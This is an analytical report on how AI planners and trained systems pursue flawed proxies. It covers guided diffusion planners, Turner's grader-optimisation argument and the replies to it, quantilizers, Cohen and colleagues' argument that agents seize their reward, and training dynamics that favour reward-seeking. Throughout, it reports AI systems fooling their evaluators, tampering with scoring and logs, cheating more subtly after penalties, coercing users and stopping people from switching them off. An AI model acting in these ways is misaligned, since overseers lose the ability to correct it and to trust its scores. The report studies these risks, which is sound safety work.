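These results don't show that inaccurate guidance caused most of the impossible plans. The test that counted these plans gave the planner only a start and a goal, and Diffuser normally handles such tasks without a reward predictor. In a smaller but more direct demonstration, Lee and Choi added guidance towards rare kinds of path. The planner then found shortcuts that Diffuser had missed, but it also produced more paths through walls. LoMAP removed many of the impossible paths and kept the shortcuts.

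LoMAP also relies on resemblance to recorded trajectories, which did not help identify failing plans in Tian and colleagues' experiments. The planned states show when a path goes through a wall, but they may not show a slightly wrong grip on a cube.

Two methods from 2026, Tian and colleagues' round-trip check and Ahmed and colleagues' video comparison, test more directly whether a plan can be carried out. Diffuser would suit such a check, because its table contains both states and actions and nothing forces them to be consistent. But a workable plan with a terrible outcome would pass all of these checks, since none of them tests whether the evaluator scored the outcome correctly.

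### The dispute over generated faces

Three months after the Diffuser paper, Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) used image generators to question a common argument about AI risk. According to that argument, human values are fragile. If one component were left out, such as the dislike of boredom, a world optimised for the rest would be worthless.

Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet systems that learn faces from photos almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as somebody writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learned values from data might make much smaller mistakes, and a world shaped by almost-right values might be almost as good as the best one.

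Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that the most face-like image according to such a system would not look human. This started a long argument, partly because people understood "most face-like" differently. One commenter took it to mean a face generator's most typical output, and got an ordinary face by setting the generator's random inputs to zero. Others took it to mean the image that a face classifier scores highest.

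On the second reading, Soares is right about ordinary classifiers, as the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues had already shown. But his claim does not hold for every classifier, because Santurkar and colleagues generated images of recognisable animals by maximising a robust classifier's score.

The generator's most probable output isn't what a designer wants either. As another commenter pointed out, the most probable essay under a language model might be a single word, like the empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found. In the single-number example, the most probable plan is τ = 0, which has a value of 0, while τ = 2 has a value of 1.

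Grace's evidence shows that a network can learn what faces look like, which many people once expected to be very hard. It doesn't show that a learned score stays accurate on whatever a search selects.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, and Ronny Fernandez, who thought Grace's points about values were strong, discussed the essay and agreed that faces and plans also differ in how well people can judge them. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face, so they notice when a generator gets one wrong. They are much worse at judging whether a plan will have good consequences, so a system trained on their judgements may learn to produce plans that merely look good to them.

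### Unrealistic plans and realistic mistakes

Jacob Cannell, who has written about AI modelled on the brain, objected that images with the highest possible score are the wrong comparison for a diffusion planner. Such a planner samples realistic plans that also score well, so giving it more computing power does not make it maximise the score. Turning up the guidance too far produces bizarre images, but people can see that and avoid it. The planning equivalent would be an unrealistic plan that doesn't work.

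Cannell expected an over-guided planner to produce what this report calls adversarial outputs, but thought the real danger was a powerful generator with an evaluator too weak to tell good plans from bad ones. That would be like asking for a picture of a happy child and getting an extremely realistic picture of a corpse.

The target formula supports the point about computing power, because with *ω* fixed, more careful sampling only brings the plans closer to the distribution the formula defines. But a designer can still search harder by raising *ω*, or by drawing many guided plans and keeping the highest-scoring one.

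Another invented example shows what raising *ω* can do. Suppose the generator produces only three plans. The good plan scores 0, a misjudged plan that is workable but harmful scores 3, and an impossible plan scores 5 because of an error in the evaluator. The table shows how often a guided generator would produce each plan.

| Guidance scale *ω* | Good plan | Misjudged plan | Impossible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
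| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 28.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 65.5% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.3% | 95.7% |

Very strong guidance produces the impossible plan, as Cannell expected, but at intermediate strengths the misjudged plan is the most common. A designer who lowered *ω* until most plans worked might therefore end up with the failure that Cannell considered dangerous. This order depends on the scores. If the impossible plan also scored 3, it would be much rarer than the misjudged one at any *ω*.

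The later experiments partly support Cannell's description. Lee and Choi's extra guidance produced more paths through walls, and Jeanneret and colleagues found that keeping faces realistic exposed a classifier's mistake about high cheekbones. Both results fit the idea that a realistic generator blocks adversarial outputs but not coherent pursuit of the proxy.

Adversarial plans can be harder to spot than bizarre images, as Tian and colleagues' exploits show, and a plan that fails can still cause harm. Those exploits came from a different kind of planner, but Diffuser's less accurate predictions give no reason to think it is immune.

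One commenter doubted that diffusion planning was strong enough to matter. To the commenter, tree search, which explores many branching sequences of actions, seemed far better at finding rare plans with very good results, but also more prone to exploiting errors in its world model. Cannell answered that tree search would not scale as well as planning entirely with neural networks.

Diffuser's maze results show that a learned planner can beat an explicit search method, MPPI, even when MPPI has perfect predictions. They don't settle the disagreement, because MPPI is not tree search and a maze does not require an unusual plan.

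### The cost of staying typical

Another objection is that, although a diffusion model keeps plans realistic, it gives up some quality by favouring plans like those in its training data. This hardly matters for faces, because the training data contain plenty of excellent examples, but it might matter a great deal for an unsolved problem, where a good plan may look very strange.

As a test, the commenter who made this objection proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then using a classifier to guide it towards faces. The commenter predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, and that most results would look nightmarish. Santurkar and colleagues' images give some reason to doubt this if the classifier is robust, but the prediction seems much more plausible with an ordinary classifier.

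Erdil made a similar point about systems that imitate people. A planner trained only on human actions might be faster than a person, but it would copy human mistakes and would not produce plans that no person would think of. Cannell replied that a diffusion planner could instead learn from trajectories simulated by a world model, which need not resemble anything people do. That would widen the range of plans, but the generator would also treat the world model's errors as realistic.

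The experiments suggest that such planners can do some new things by combining familiar pieces. Diffuser, for example, joined two familiar halves into new V-shaped paths. Such combinations may achieve a lot, but guidance can't do much if the generator almost never produces the necessary pieces. The robot policy that Alrasheed and colleagues used produced few useful actions on unfamiliar tasks.

A *quantilizer* controls the same trade-off with a stricter rule. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1%, no action can become more than a hundred times as likely as it was in the starting distribution, so an action that people would take once in a million cases is chosen at most once in ten thousand. Classifier guidance has no such limit, and in the table above it makes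 the impossible plan almost a million times as likely at *ω* = 5.

Given the same three plans, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% would choose the impossible plan 0.01% of the time, the misjudged plan 10% of the time and the good plan otherwise. With *q* = 0.1%, it would choose the misjudged plan 99.9% of the time. Quantilizing protects well against very rare errors, but not against harmful plans common enough to fill the top fraction.

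Erdil raised a related problem. A quantilizer might try to build a powerful AI that maximises some score, because that action might be reasonably common among human actions and also rank highly. Quantilization limits the probability of the action but not what happens afterwards.

Erdil's broader objection was that good average performance isn't enough when a single error can do unlimited damage. If a face generator produces a monster once in a million images, nobody is hurt, and the developers can correct the model. But there may be no chance to correct a planner if an equally rare mistake causes a catastrophe. A planner that made a thousand important decisions a day would reach its millionth in less than three years.

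Fernandez answered that this would still be much better than the outcome many people feared, in which most highly capable systems steer towards a worthless world. Occasionally making a terrible decision is a very different failure from consistently working towards a terrible outcome, even if both start with an error in a learned score. Erdil was not reassured, because with many such systems making decisions, something would eventually go wrong.

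## Is an agent that fools its own evaluator dangerous?

Erdil and Fernandez compared a planner that occasionally makes a terrible decision with a system that works steadily towards a terrible outcome. An agent that looks for whatever its own evaluator rates highest might instead settle on a nonsensical plan, carry it out and achieve nothing. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should never build such an agent. Some people who replied accepted that it would fail but doubted that its failure would be dangerous.

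### Turner's argument

Turner, who wrote the first of three essays on the subject with Garrett Baker, considers an AI with two parts. An *actor* proposes plans, and a *grader*, Turner's word for the evaluator, rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train the actor to find plans with the highest possible rating. The argument then runs as follows:

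1. If the training works, the actor wants high ratings. Diamonds matter to it only as one way of getting them.
2. The grader makes errors, and a plan that triggers a large overestimate is worth as much to the actor as a plan that really makes diamonds.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10⁵⁰ plans of fifty steps.
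4. In a space that large, some plan almost certainly gets a higher rating by misleading the grader than any honest plan can get.
5. A capable enough actor finds such a plan, so it stops making diamonds.

This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, because the search covers every error the grader could make. Turner thinks the problem has little to do with how complicated the goal is, and that a grader for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry would fail in the same way. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

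Turner argues that improving the grader along with the actor doesn't solve the problem. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but in Turner's view this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it. Adding more graders doesn't remove the conflict either, because the actor still gains by fooling all of them.

Steps 4 and 5 are the weakest. If one plan in 10²⁰ fooled the grader at every length, probably no five-step plan would fool it, but about 10³⁰ fifty-step plans would. However, the fraction may change with length, and no real search examines all 10⁵⁰ fifty-step plans. CEM examined 9,000 plans, which was enough to do harm on the Wall task but not on PushT or PointMaze with the same kind of world model. The argument shows what happens in the limit of very strong search, and experiments are needed to find out how close a particular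 planner is to that limit.

### A child who wants high ratings

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can give him one of two motives. *Evaluation-child* wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. *Value-child* wants to work hard and behave well.

At first both boys study. Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother. He then notices that the model rates plans slightly higher when they involve spending time near the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. He studies a little less and spends time around the gym. As he grows cleverer, he finds stranger quirks in the model. Perhaps drawing certain symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes it return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to draw the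 symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work.

*Grader-optimisation*, Turner's name for the first boy's way of thinking, means that the agent is mainly or only after a high rating. Planning with an evaluator is not enough to qualify, since both boys make plans and compare them. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator to have fun, whereas a grader-optimiser would be just as happy with a plan that only sounded fun. Turner added this definition after several readers took the essays as an attack on all planning.

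The term also excludes graders used only in training. Rewarding an agent for touching diamonds may produce an agent that wants diamonds rather than rewards.

The exploits in Turner's examples would have very different results. Suppose the grader predicts the world a hundred years ahead and counts the diamonds in it. According to Turner, the top plan might exploit an error in the prediction, in which case there are no diamonds. It might exploit a badly defined diamond detector and fill the world with something else. Or it might produce many real diamonds that last only until the count. The first is an adversarial output, but the other two are workable plans with a bad outcome. The argument implies that the designers won't get what they wanted, but not which of these results they will get instead.

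### An evaluator in the head and an evaluator in the world

The objection most relevant to danger came from a commenter who thought Turner had conflated two situations. In one, the grader is part of the real world, like a supervisor who watches what an AI does and then gives it a mark. In the other, the grader evaluates only plans inside the agent's head, before the agent acts. The commenter agreed that a plan could fool the second kind of grader too, but saw no connection between that and taking dangerous actions.

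An agent rated by a supervisor differs from one that rates its own plans in when it gets the rating. If a supervisor rates the agent after it acts, the agent can raise the rating by changing the world, including by deceiving the supervisor or taking control of the rating itself. An agent with an internal evaluator has its high rating before it acts. Carrying out the plan doesn't raise that rating, so the agent doesn't need money, allies or computers to get it or protect it.

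Turner answered that the essays had always been about graders inside an agent's mind. He agreed that these are easier to fool in open-ended domains, because such domains allow exponentially more plans and more can happen in them. A real-world situation that manipulates its judge is probably much easier to construct than a position in the video game *Dota 2* that does so, because the real-world situation can exploit the judge's insecurities and memories.

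This answers half of the objection well. It explains why an agent planning in the real world would be more likely to fool its grader, but not why a plan that fools the grader would be dangerous rather than useless. That depends on what the plan does when the agent carries it out.

### A plan made of nonsense actions

Acquiring power takes many steps that depend on one another, and a search for evaluator errors doesn't select for steps that fit together. A robot that carries out a meaningless jumble of motor commands may only twitch, which gives it no power over anybody. Similarly, Turner expects that a person who somehow maximised over everything that influences human decisions would probably end up with a garbage plan that left them twitching on the floor.

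A single action can cause a serious accident. An AI that controls a drug pump might choose among 100 flow rates every minute, one of which is lethal. If the plan that fools its evaluator amounts to 50 random settings, it has a 39% chance of including the lethal one. The chance that it contains a particular sequence of five settings, as a deliberate scheme might require, is about one in 200 million. The simulated reactor in Boney and colleagues' experiment exceeded its pressure limit in much the same way, though no part of the plan was aimed at damage.

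The harm from a nonsense plan depends mostly on how much a single action can do and whether anyone can undo it. A chatbot's nonsense wastes the reader's time, but it could be disastrous if it were sent to an account with permission to delete a hospital's records. Ordinary engineering helps. For example, a valve that physically cannot open too far protects against a jumble of commands, because the jumble contains no coherent attempt to get around the limit.

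But actions that look like nonsense may still work. In an interview with AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, Adam Gleave described training agents to beat one specific opponent at games such as sumo wrestling. This was often easy, and the winning agent could exploit a bug in its opponent by behaving in a way that looked very silly. The network it fooled was another player in the environment, so fooling it won the match. An agent that found a similar weakness in a guard, a market or a security system would get real results from behaviour that made no sense to an observer.

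The rest of the plan matters too, and the form of the evaluator's error determines how much it still affects the rating. If the blackboard symbols added five points whatever else evaluation-child did, his best plan would be to study hard and draw the symbols as well. If they made the rating ten million regardless, nothing else he did that day would affect it. Exploits that add up small cues, like those of many image classifiers, could therefore appear as odd additions to a competent plan. That plan might be good, or the evaluator might have misjudged it.

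### A plan that persuades a simulated judge

The most elaborate grader Turner considers is a simulation of enhanced humans who think about a plan for 5,000 years and then report how many diamonds it would produce. Turner argues that some long sequence of actions would impair the simulated people's thinking, so that they stopped early and returned a huge number. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that a careful judge wouldn't look at the plan at first. Dai would spend 4,999 years slowly improving the judges and their AI helpers, and return an error message if looking still seemed unsafe. Turner answered that only a perfectly robust procedure would be enough.

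If the plan's text persuades the simulated judges, that text has no effect when the agent carries out the plan unless a real person comes across it. The danger then depends on the rest of the plan, and the rating carries no information about that. If the search filled in the remaining steps at random, the result is the nonsense case again. If they came from a generator that writes realistic plans, the agent carries out a realistic plan that nobody has effectively checked.

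The persuasion itself could do harm in two ways. First, a faithful simulation of a person responds to the same arguments as the person, so a speech that wins over evaluation-child's model of his mother might also win over his mother when he recites it. Second, if real people rather than a simulation review the plans, they are exposed to the persuasion before the agent carries out any plan.

In a footnote, Turner describes a more direct route from a fooled grader to catastrophe. Evaluation-child may not be clever enough to invent an argument that makes his model of his mother return the maximum rating, but he could plan to write a superintelligent AI on the school computers and instruct it to invent the argument. He imagines the AI persuading his mother, so the plan gets a perfect rating. He then carries out the plan and creates a real superintelligence that nobody has made safe.

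Turner adds that such plans could be the most common ones. Suppose each step allows ten possible actions, persuading the model directly takes 1,000 particular steps, and building the AI takes 900. The remaining steps can be anything, so among long plans of equal length, 10¹⁰⁰ times as many build the AI as persuade the model directly. An agent that picked at random among plans with the maximum rating would almost certainly build the AI.

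This does link fooling an internal grader to dangerous action, but the same counting can support the opposite conclusion. If a meaningless pattern of 20 steps also produced the maximum rating, plans containing it would outnumber the plans that build an AI by 10⁸⁸⁰ to one. The footnote's conclusion holds only if the grader has no short, meaningless exploits, and every evaluator whose exploits researchers have studied closely seems to have some. A generator that writes working code far more readily than gibberish could make the AI-building plans more likely again. The agent would also need to be able to write a superintelligence, and to have a world model good enough to predict that the superintelligence would be persuasive.

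### Can a capable planner do without a grader?

The commenter who distinguished the two kinds of grader also doubted that there was any alternative to generating several plans and choosing the best, a powerful method for which nobody had a safe substitute. Until somebody found one, the commenter thought, the closest thing to a solution was to plan in much the same way but use a score that gave the AI no incentive to disempower people.

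Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, went further. Byrnes thought that human brains choose plans more or less by optimising the output of a grader, and that a generally intelligent AI would have to do the same. In people, the grader is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea. It is hard to imagine someone acting without that feeling, but most people, unlike hedonists, don't make plans for the sake of having it.

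Turner accepted this distinction and had no objection to an AI that lists plans and grades them. After talking more with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to unclear writing in the essays. Byrnes expected disaster mainly from a grader that was specified in advance and never updated, that graded plans only on their consequences, and that was applied to an enormous range of unconventional plans. A grader that kept learning as the agent's options widened, and that gave lower grades to plans that seemed sketchy, might do much better.

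Dai pointed out that people fall for scams, join cults and adopt crazy ideologies even though they don't search through all possible plans. Turner, who reported considering three plans at most on a typical occasion, blamed this mostly on other people, who design ideas to win converts. Dai replied that many such ideas come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. Dai added that an AI might need to search as much as the whole of human society does to be as competent, and that it might then come across harmful ideas just as often. Turner conceded that such ideas might be more common than the essays had assumed, but maintained that an agent that sets out to find them is in far more danger than one that sometimes stumbles on them.

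Dai's examples also suggest that an agent with a fooled evaluator can be dangerous. Someone who adopts a terrible ideology can still hold a job, raise money and recruit friends, and may work for the cause for decades. The error affects their judgement of what is worth doing but leaves their other abilities intact, so it resembles a misjudged plan much more than random noise. In people, at least, limited search with a fallible evaluator can lead to sustained and competent harm.

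### Would a reflective agent avoid fooling itself?

Turner's alternative to grader-optimisation is an agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own thinking. Before searching, it predicts that if it examined every possible plan and took the top-rated one, it would choose a plan that fools it and end up with few diamonds. So it spends its time improving its methods of diamond synthesis instead. It may still make mistakes, but it has a reason to avoid the searches that would produce the worst ones.

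Vivek Hebbar, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more formal version. Let *U* be what the agent ultimately cares about and *E* the evaluator it uses to estimate *U*. The agent uses *E* to rate the plan "search widely for whatever maximises *E*". If *E* is good enough to account for the fact that some plans score high on *E* and low on *U*, it gives the search plan a low rating, and the agent doesn't carry it out.

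Such an agent needs an evaluator that is reliable about its own weaknesses, even if it is unreliable about much else. If the agent compared thousands of search methods and took the top-rated one, it would also be selecting for errors in that judgement. The agent also needs to care about something other than the rating. Dai doubted that people fit Hebbar's description, since they don't know what their ideal *U* is. But he thought they could still learn to distrust their evaluations by noticing which past decisions they came to regret.

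A reflective agent can also be wrong. One reader imagined value-child learning from a popular neuroscience book that surgery can change the brain, then asking a friend to operate on him to make him more hard-working, which would kill him. Turner agreed that this could happen and called it an error that value-child was not looking for. It is also an example of a plan that is fatal even though it doesn't work.

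Reflection does not change the aim of an agent that really wants high ratings. Turner describes a man called Bill who wants only to believe that he has acquired diamonds, and who studies neuroscience to delude himself more effectively. A critic of the essays pointed out that this is not self-defeating. If Bill reflected, he might check that he would still be around to enjoy the belief after a planned brain modification, but he would not start looking for diamonds.

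So the designers have to give the agent the right aim. The same critic argued that this brings back the original problem, because trainers who can't tell which of the agent's plans are good will sometimes reward the wrong ones, and the agent will learn to value something else. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives this some support. It argues that a system is more likely to exploit a learned helper, such as a reward model, if the helper supplies the system's training signal, and less likely to if the system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects the system's internal workings.

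Defenders of Turner's view replied that training an agent to value diamonds doesn't require a grader that can withstand every plan the agent might think of. People have trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by giving it feedback, without defining a backflip precisely. Small differences in values may not matter much either. In Turner's example, two people are fanatical about diamonds, but one prefers pink and the other white. Both would make diamonds, however intelligent they became.

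But as Byrnes pointed out, an AI that values diamonds values them as it understands them, and its idea of a diamond may differ from its designers' in more than colour. If it makes enormous quantities of some other crystal that is easier to make, the designers will see a loophole, but the AI will count the crystals as diamonds and find no mistake to correct, however long it reflects. Its ability to avoid fooling itself makes it less likely to settle on useless behaviour that its evaluator wrongly rates highly, such as twitching on the floor, and more likely to succeed in making the wrong crystals.

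## What makes pursuit of the proxy coherent

To make the wrong crystals in enormous quantities, an AI needs raw materials, factories and no interference from people. Its concept of a diamond also has to match the same crystal every time. Most of the exploits in the experiments couldn't support production on that scale, because a robot can't use a quirk in its evaluator to build a factory. Coherent pursuit of the proxy becomes more likely when something blocks the easy exploits, or when a single strategy raises the score in almost every situation.

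### Scores that come from executed outcomes

A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about what reinforcement learning selects for, imagines someone who builds a powerful AI to improve their health and rewards it based on their heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. If the evaluator scores only what the sensors record after the AI has acted, a persuasive exercise plan earns no reward until the step count rises. This removes exploits that depend on a plan's wording or on a false forecast.

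Executing the plan shrinks the set of behaviours that share a high score, but the set still includes every way of moving the sensors, good or bad. The AI could suggest a walk, or it could have someone tie the step counter to a dog. Wang and colleagues describe evaluators as compressing many different behaviours into the same score. Automatic checkers for mathematics and code are an example, even though they test real results and people often assume they are hard to fool. A model that guesses the right answer and invents the working gets the same reward as one that reasoned its way there.

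Execution also makes search slow. In the toy example, a blind search needed about ten billion draws to find the ten-step plan. At one real attempt per second, that would take about 317 years. A system that learns from executed outcomes therefore needs a fast simulator, partial credit for single steps, or a way to predict results without trying everything.

### Predictions that hold over many steps

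Suppose each step of a plan has a 99% chance of going as the world model predicts, and one wrong prediction ruins the plan. A ten-step plan then works 90% of the time, a hundred-step plan 37% and a 500-step plan less than 1%. The 500-step plan would work 90% of the time only if each prediction were right about 99.98% of the time. Search makes these odds worse, because it tends to select plans that the model overrates.

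Agrawal and colleagues measure this optimism as a *model-simulator gap*, the cost of a plan in the simulator minus its cost in the world model. A large gap means the plan looked better than it was. With no gap, the plan does what the world model predicted, but the score may still be wrong.

An accurate world model therefore removes plans that succeed only in the prediction, including the realistic-looking ones that defeated Tian and colleagues' novelty scores. It leaves plans that the proxy misjudges and makes them more likely to work. In the commenter's darkest version of the health example, the AI forces its user to do cardio training under threat of death and stops anyone from switching it off. To succeed, the AI has to foresee what the user, the neighbours and the police will do. Replanning is a poor substitute for this foresight, because an AI that fails to prevent a shutdown usually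 can't try again.

### Retraining the evaluator on the exploits

Designers can also improve the evaluator. They run the search, have people check the top-scoring outputs, add the ones the evaluator overrated to its training data with corrected scores, and train it again. Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, work in a similar way. One network makes pictures while another learns to tell them from real photos, and both keep improving. If the second network stopped learning, the first could drift towards whatever pictures the second overrated.

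In the toy example, one plan in a million triggers an error, and one in ten billion is the complete ten-step plan that paralyses people's faces into smiles. Suppose each round of retraining removes 90% of the remaining errors.

| Rounds of retraining | Plans that trigger an error | Chance that the search meets an error before the ten-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 99.99% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
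| 4 | 1 in 10 billion | 50% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 billion | 9% |
| 6 | 1 in a trillion | 1% |

Once the evaluator's errors are rarer than one in ten billion, the search usually finds the coherent plan before it finds an error. The search and the generator are unchanged, but the evaluator has fewer errors that are easier to find than the plan.

The 90% figure assumes that correcting a few exploits also corrects many similar ones. Suppose instead that the original errors are a thousand unrelated quirks, each with a probability of one in a billion, and that retraining removes only the quirks people have found. Even if it removed 999 of them, the last one would still be ten times as common as the plan.

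Whether the coherent plan serves the true objective depends first on what the people checking it can see. If they watch the plan being carried out, they notice the paralysis and correct the score. If they see only photographs of the faces, they confirm the high score, and retraining removes easier ways to get a high score but leaves the misjudged plan in place.

The outcome also depends on how hard the good plans are to find. Suppose a twelve-step plan would actually make people happy, and each of its steps also has a probability of 0.1. If both plans score 10 and the search stops at the first one it finds, it ends with the paralysed faces in 99 runs out of 100. If the evaluator gives the good plan 11, a search of ten trillion draws would almost certainly find both plans and choose the good one, while a search of a hundred billion would probably find only the harmful one. Stronger search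 can therefore help, but only if the evaluator ranks the best plans correctly and doesn't mistakenly score a bad plan even higher.

Retraining can select for errors that people miss. Suppose a model has 100 crude ways of cheating for every subtle one, and each round of checking removes 90% of the crude ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. After three rounds, the subtle ones outnumber the crude ones by about seven to one. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator often settle on shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

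### A proxy that keeps its meaning

A step count means the same thing at a billion as at a thousand, so an AI that has learned to produce steps can use the same skills on a larger scale. More money, machines and time all help. A smile classifier's highest scores, however, may go to static, red cheeks and printed patterns, which have so little in common that skill at producing one is of little use for producing the others. Adversarial training may help give a classifier's high scores a more consistent meaning, as it did with robust image classifiers.

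This condition removes exploits that depend on the evaluator behaving erratically on unfamiliar inputs, but the proxy still differs from the true objective. For example, the user who has to exercise under threat of death really does take many steps, which satisfies the proxy but not the true objective.

A system can pursue a proxy coherently even if the proxy means nothing to people, as long as the same kind of outcome keeps scoring well for long enough to be worth working towards. Suppose a camera-based score accumulates every second, and a system has found one picture of static that scores highly. The system then has a reason to print the picture, fix it in front of the lens and stop people from taking it down. The picture is an adversarial output, but the system could plan the work of keeping it there very competently.

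In reinforcement learning, the system has to infer from its rewards what to aim for. If a racing game always rewards winning, "win the race" describes the rewards well. If the game instead punishes winning whenever some irrelevant object is on the track, and has hundreds of such exceptions, the shortest accurate description may be "do whatever gets rewarded". A messy proxy could therefore make a system less likely to pursue a fixed outcome and more likely to become a reward-seeker.

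### A system that can affect how it is scored

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a capable enough agent would take control of its own reward. In the paper's main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent plans to get as much reward as it can, but must learn from experience what the reward depends on.

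Everything the agent has seen is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. These two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nothing blocks the camera, so ordinary experience doesn't show the agent which is true. The agent can easily test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward does come through the camera, so the agent receives a 1 and drops the box hypothesis.

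From then on, its best plan is to keep a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. People would want to remove the paper, so the agent gains by stopping them. It can also always make its future reward slightly safer by spending more resources on protection, which leaves fewer for people. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect catastrophic consequences.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

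1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of learning more.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. The experiment costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, some course of action open to the agent probably achieves it.
6. An agent much more capable than its opponents can probably beat them, if winning is possible at all.

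A made-up example shows how weak the third assumption can be. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 time steps left, and the experiment takes one step and loses the agent 1 unit of reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 0.01 × 999 × 0.4, or about 4 units, which is more than the 1 unit lost. The agent would leave the camera alone only if it put the probability below about 0.25%, or below about 0.00025% with a million steps left.

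The fourth assumption looks more fragile. If there is a 1% chance that somebody notices the experiment and permanently shuts the agent down, the expected loss rises by about 6 units, and the experiment is no longer worthwhile. An agent that expected to become harder to stop might wait, but supervision during training could matter a great deal. Cohen and colleagues list short planning horizons, physical isolation and imitation of people among the approaches that might avoid the problem.

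A more basic objection is that the argument starts with an agent that already plans to maximise reward. A commenter on *Models don't get reward* argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning may not be trying to maximise anything. If they are, training made them do so, and they may be maximising something other than reward. Even a system that did pursue reward would probably not pursue reward from future episodes. A language model usually receives no reward once its training ends, so it may have no camera to cover. The objection doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the argument depend on what kind of system the training produces.

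If the agent controls its scoring, it doesn't need to find errors in the evaluator, and retraining the evaluator doesn't help because the agent can bypass it. Wang and colleagues rank exploits on a four-level scale. The lowest level involves surface features such as length and flattery, and the highest involves such control over scoring, including rewriting tests and tampering with logs.

The commenter with the health example points out that tampering does not require foresight. A system might accidentally interfere with its reward slightly, get a higher reward, do it more often, and eventually do it reliably. Whether a system plans ahead is therefore a separate question from whether it treats the scoring as something it can change. For example, the AI that forces its user to exercise plans ahead but leaves the scoring alone.

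### Training that favours a general strategy

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives a simple starting point for explaining how training might lead a system to start pursuing its score. In this model, a pattern of thinking spreads during training to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes the pattern to be selected, and patterns that are common at the start have an advantage.

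Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes such pressures quantitatively. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to explain why a model's trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures cause the change. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

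The *Price equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology, shows how selection of this kind works. Suppose that a training step multiplies the probability of each output by 1 + *η*(*R* − *R̄*), where *R* is the output's reward, *R̄* is the average reward and *η* is a small constant. If *T* is the average level of some trait, it changes by

Δ*T* = *η* Cov(*t*, *R*),

where *t* is the trait's level in a single output and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to get more reward. The reward function doesn't have to mention the trait.

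If a fraction *p* of the outputs have the trait and those outputs earn *D* more reward on average than the rest, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*)*D*. A trait therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. With the same *D*, it spreads about 25 times as fast when 50% of outputs have it as when 1% do.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a simple system that chose from a fixed table of actions. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and the experiments varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with that quality. Traits with a positive correlation became more common and those with a negative correlation became less common, although the reward function stayed the same.

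There is evidence from larger models too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used how common behaviours were before reinforcement learning, and how much the reward favoured them, to predict how they would change during training. A related equation, with a single constant fitted on one run, predicted the reward gains in 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

### Why variety matters

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to show why. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about how the attempt will be scored or doesn't. If *p* is the probability that it does, the expected reward is

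*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

where *a* is the average reward with such reasoning and *b* is the average without it. The post calls *b* the *local skill*, because it consists of habits that suit one environment and may be useless in others. If *a* is larger than *b*, training makes reward-seeking more common. But while *p* is small, nearly all of the practice goes to the local skill, which may catch up before reward-seeking has spread.

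Training in many environments may favor reasoning about the score over local skills. Reasoning about the score in one environment may make the same reasoning more likely in all the others, while local skills have to develop separately. If the total amount of training is fixed and split evenly across a hundred environments, each local skill gets a hundredth of the practice, but the general habit still benefits from all of it.

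As a simplified example, suppose reward-seeking transfers perfectly between *N* environments and local skills don't transfer at all. Let *a* stay at 0.8 while *b* starts at 0.2, and let everything learn by plain gradient ascent at the same rate. While *p* is small, 1/*p* falls at a rate of *N*(*a* − *b*), and the log-odds of *b* rise at a rate of *b*(1 − *b*). Adding up the fall in 1/*p* until *b* reaches *a* gives about 3.9*N*, so reward-seeking wins if this is larger than the starting value of 1/*p*.

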